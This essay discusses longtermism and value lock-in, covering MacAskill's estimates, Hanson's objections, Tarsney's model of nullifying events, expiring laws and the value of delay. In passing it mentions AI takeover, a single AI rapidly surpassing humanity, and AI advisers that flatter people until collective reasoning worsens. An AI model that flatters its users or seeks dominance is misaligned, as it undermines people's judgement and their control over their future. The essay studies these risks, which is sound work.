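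A government that holds power for a short time may be able to keep it permanently, by reaching what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". It uses 10 secure years to secure another 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that this risk halves with each period. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is then about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10%, its chance of surviving ten periods is 35%, and it will eventually fall. The point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill considers it possible that the American founders have already passed this point, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI comes to enforce institutions based on their ideas.

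Settling space could make the distribution of resources permanent, even without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners may be able to keep it for as long as they like. The first claims could come surprisingly soon after AI speeds up industry. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives out in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies.

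The rule for sharing out these systems would then matter for as long as they stayed habitable. "First come, first served" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled rule could also go wrong. For instance, legislators might give every person an equal share without noticing that a digital person could claim more by making a million copies of herself before the shares were allocated. Legislators who thought of space as a distant curiosity might pass a bill written by launch companies without examining the rule at all.

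### Long lives, designed minds and altered beliefs

Death has always limited how long a ruler's views could last, but digital minds don't age, and medicine might one day stop ageing in people. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Power could also become entrenched without a tyrant. If a country debates a treatment for ageing only as a question of health spending, it may overlook that judges with life appointments and founders with controlling shares would keep their power for centuries. Term limits would be much easier to pass before the treatment arrives.

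People in power could preserve their values after they die by choosing what their successors will want. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with designed preferences, and thinks parents might also be able to choose their children's values. A dictator whose citizens were designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them. Democracies face a less obvious danger, which is losing a way to correct their moral mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones accept better ideas, and moral progress may depend on something similar. This would stop if each generation designed the next to share its convictions. A society that could do this in 1900 would probably have designed both men and women to find it natural for wives to obey their husbands.

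People may also learn to alter their own minds precisely. They could make their religious faith immune to any evidence, or their loyalty to a party irrevocable. Communities might expect members to do this, to prove they would never be tempted by a view the community found abhorrent. This could make poor calibration permanent. If 20 well-calibrated people are each 95% confident of a different claim and make themselves completely certain of it, on average one of them will be permanently wrong. Such errors would matter most for the long run if the same people also held power for a very long time.

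### How much this century could settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500, and a fall of a third would leave about 1,667.

This figure is consistent with two different scenarios for the century. In the first, there is a one in three chance that events completely settle whether the good future happens, and a two in three chance that they settle nothing. In the second, events are certain to shift the odds, but only partly, so that by 2100 the chance of the good future is either 79% or 21%. Finding the few decisions that could be final would be urgent in the first scenario, while the many decisions that each shift the odds would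 matter more in the second.

The estimate is MacAskill's judgement, and he supports it with several other judgements. He cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, on one definition of AGI. He thinks it more likely than not that AGI would lead to explosive technological progress and industrial growth, and fairly likely that this would concentrate power. He also expects people who can entrench their power or ideology to try, as they often have. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, leaving rivals time to adapt, should put the reduction well below a third.

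### Whether any power could resist competition

Hanson doubts the case for value lock-in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that living forever does not give anyone stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlast any person, yet their values change greatly. Software can also last forever, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots". He also argues that living forever does not help anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with each other.

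*AGI and Lock-in* partly explains how an institution could keep its values stable. The proposed institution would check every change against a stored original, which doesn't happen when new residents change a city's values or someone updates a program. But the institution would have to keep improving its systems to hold off rivals, and an original from 2035 might not be able to interpret its successor from 2135 well enough to detect a change in the successor's goals.

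Hanson concludes that lock-in by takeover requires one power to impose its will everywhere. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system rapidly surpassing all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on that scenario. If defence is easy, several powers could coexist and each keep its own values. And if AI speeds up its own improvement, a small lead can grow. Suppose two countries are six months apart and each takes a year to double its capability the first time. The leader stays about 1.4 times as capable if every later doubling also takes a year, but is nearly five times as capable after 22.5 months if each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

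If neither condition holds, competition might determine the values of the future by favoring whichever ones helped their holders grow and win. Those values might eventually become stable, but what people concluded during the AI transition would have had little influence on them. That would be a serious problem for the argument, because it would undermine both the first premise and the fifth. Hanson's other point about competition is weaker. He expects any power that dominated Earth to meet alien rivals in about a billion years, so nothing could last forever, but a bad constitution that lasted a billion years would be permanent enough for the argument.

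### How persistence affects the value of acting

We can partly calculate how long an effect must last to matter. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work that adds 10,000 years of healthy life, which counts as 1 unit of value. The other slightly reduces the risk that humanity will die out within 1,000 years. Its benefit lasts until a "nullifying event" makes the original success irrelevant. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the rise of a new civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if it had died out.

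If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the second option is approximately

p × v ÷ r

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's labour for 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With v at 600,000 units, p × v is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the second option is better only if r is below that, or about one event in 80 million years.

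If humanity settles other stars, the value of civilisation grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settled region expands in every direction. The second option is then better if r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. The table shows its value as a multiple of the public health option's value.

| Nullifying events | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---:|---:|
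| One in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One in 100,000 years | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| One in a million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

Tarsney chose most of his figures to count against the long-term option. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future civilisation on Earth were worth 100 times as much per year as today's, the limit for an Earth-bound humanity would rise to about 0.006.

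The model could also apply to attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. An improvement with an even chance of disappearing every 50 years has an r of about 0.014, which is above all of these limits. If the effects of better reasoning fade that quickly, the wash-out objection succeeds. It also succeeds if the improvement would soon have happened anyway. A country that creates independent courts now, but would otherwise have created them in 40 years, gains only 40 years of better justice. Lock-in mechanisms matter because they could make r thousands of times smaller for a few decisions.

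Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty favours the long-term option. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nullifying events happen once every 1,000 years on average, and a 1% chance that they happen once every 100,000 years. In the model with space settlement, the average of the two values is about 332, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives a more extreme example in which several unlikely assumptions have a combined probability of about one in a trillion, yet make the long-term option over 100 billion times as valuable as the other. Many philosophers distrust conclusions that depend on such tiny chances. The chances are also hard to agree on. A reviewer of the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) suggested that some of them might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

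If lock-in this century is as likely as MacAskill thinks, the case for lasting effects does not depend on such small probabilities. It may still apply to few decisions. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argues that the best option may be the one that is best for the distant future less often than many people suppose. This is much more likely to be true of a decision about the constitution of an AI-enforced government than of one about an ordinary budget.

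### Considerations nobody has thought of

A decision could have lasting effects without anyone being able to tell whether those effects would be good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and never considered that they could do far more good by bringing the scientific revolution forward. Present-day estimates of a decision's long-run effects may also omit the most important considerations.

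Suppose a society judges, from everything it knows, that a proposed treaty on digital minds is 10 points better than no treaty, but considerations it has never thought of could add or subtract 100. If the society can assume that the unknown effects average zero, the treaty is still worth 10 points. But new technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which suggests a negative average. On the other hand, people may notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, which suggests a positive one. If the average could as reasonably be −20 as +20, the society can't say whether the treaty is a good idea.

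Greaves and MacAskill reply that people never have complete information, but a decision can still be reasonable given what they know. They also suggest grouping the unknown possibilities and giving the group a probability and a value. Critics answer that any such value would be arbitrary. A drug company can estimate the risk of unforeseen side effects from thousands of earlier drugs, but nobody has seen how any decision turned out after a million years.

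One response is to avoid final commitments and leave the choice to better-informed successors. This also relies on uncertain judgements, because the successors might use their freedom badly or the measures that protect it might backfire. Better collective reasoning has an advantage here because it raises the chance that someone will notice a missing consideration in time. A medieval ruler who paid for open enquiry would probably have helped his successors more than one who paid for a crusade, though he couldn't have said how. However, enquiry also led to nuclear weapons, and we don't yet know whether its benefits will outweigh its harms in the end. This uncertainty is a strong reason to distrust anyone who claims to know which permanent arrangement would be best, but it doesn't refute the premise that some decisions will have lasting effects.

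### Laws that expire

The simplest way to keep a commitment from becoming permanent is to give it an end date. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed this for every constitution and law because he thought no generation had the right to bind the next. Using tables of death rates, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so he proposed a limit of 19 years. He thought the power to repeal a law was not enough, because factions and vested interests could prevent a majority from using it.

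Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions and make property insecure as each deadline approached. His objection is strongest for rules that people need to plan around, such as those on home ownership. It is weaker for a first law on AI rights or on claims to other stars, because few people have made plans that depend on such a law and legislators still know very little about the subject.

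Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws also depended on people dying. If the people who wrote a law were still in office when it expired, they would be the ones deciding whether to renew it. If people lived very long lives, expiry dates would need to be combined with term limits or a rule that a different body decides on renewal.

The satellite network Intelsat, which began under interim agreements, shows that a temporary arrangement can end even when it favours a powerful member, though perhaps late. The American company Comsat started with about 61% of the ownership because the United States had most of the technology. By the time the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, about three years later than planned, other countries had gained experience and bargaining power, and Comsat lost its majority of the votes. But the members could still renegotiate everything that mattered. Owning most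 of the network didn't give Comsat military power, and the members didn't have to bring back anything already sent out of reach.

Some acts in the AI transition would be much harder to reverse than a law. A licence to settle a star 100 light years away can expire, but the settlers will not hear about it for a century, and it may be impossible to remove them if they ignore it. A permit to create a new kind of digital mind can also expire, but the minds will still exist, and deleting them may be a grave wrong. An expiry date helps in these cases only if the law also delays the act.

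### When waiting helps

Waiting is valuable only if the later decision is likely to be better. Suppose a society has a 60% chance of deciding well today. It could wait 20 years, but someone might seize control in the meantime and make the decision alone, with a 30% chance of deciding well. The table shows the overall chance of a good decision if the society waits.

| Society's chance of deciding well after 20 years | 10% risk of a seizure of control | 30% risk of a seizure of control |
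|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 48% | 44% |
| 60% | 57% | 51% |
| 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 80% | 75% | 65% |

If reasoning stays the same, waiting makes a good decision less likely in both columns. If the risk is 30%, even an improvement from 60% to 70% does not justify the delay. If reasoning is getting worse, perhaps because people increasingly rely on advisers that flatter them, the society should decide now, or at least decide now how to protect the people and institutions that still reason well. Delaying the training of an AI model likewise helps only if researchers use the time to learn about its dangers.

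Delay can also favour those who benefit from present arrangements, such as companies that own digital minds and may grow rich enough to block a later change. A moratorium on claims in space that binds only the countries that sign it will help those that don't. Legislators can reduce these advantages by making the temporary rule costly to those who want to keep it. For example, they could let companies run AI systems during the delay but hold part of the profits in a fund until legislators pass a permanent law on who owns them.

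The greatest danger may come from the authority that enforces the delay. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox": a society may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from fixing its values too early. Hanson has made a similar objection to the long reflection, and his review argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself become the source of lock-in. An authority created for 10 years might find reasons to stay for 20. The safest delays would therefore need little new power to enforce. A rule that every country can check for itself, such as a ban on launching settlement craft, is safer in this respect than one that requires a world agency to inspect every computer.
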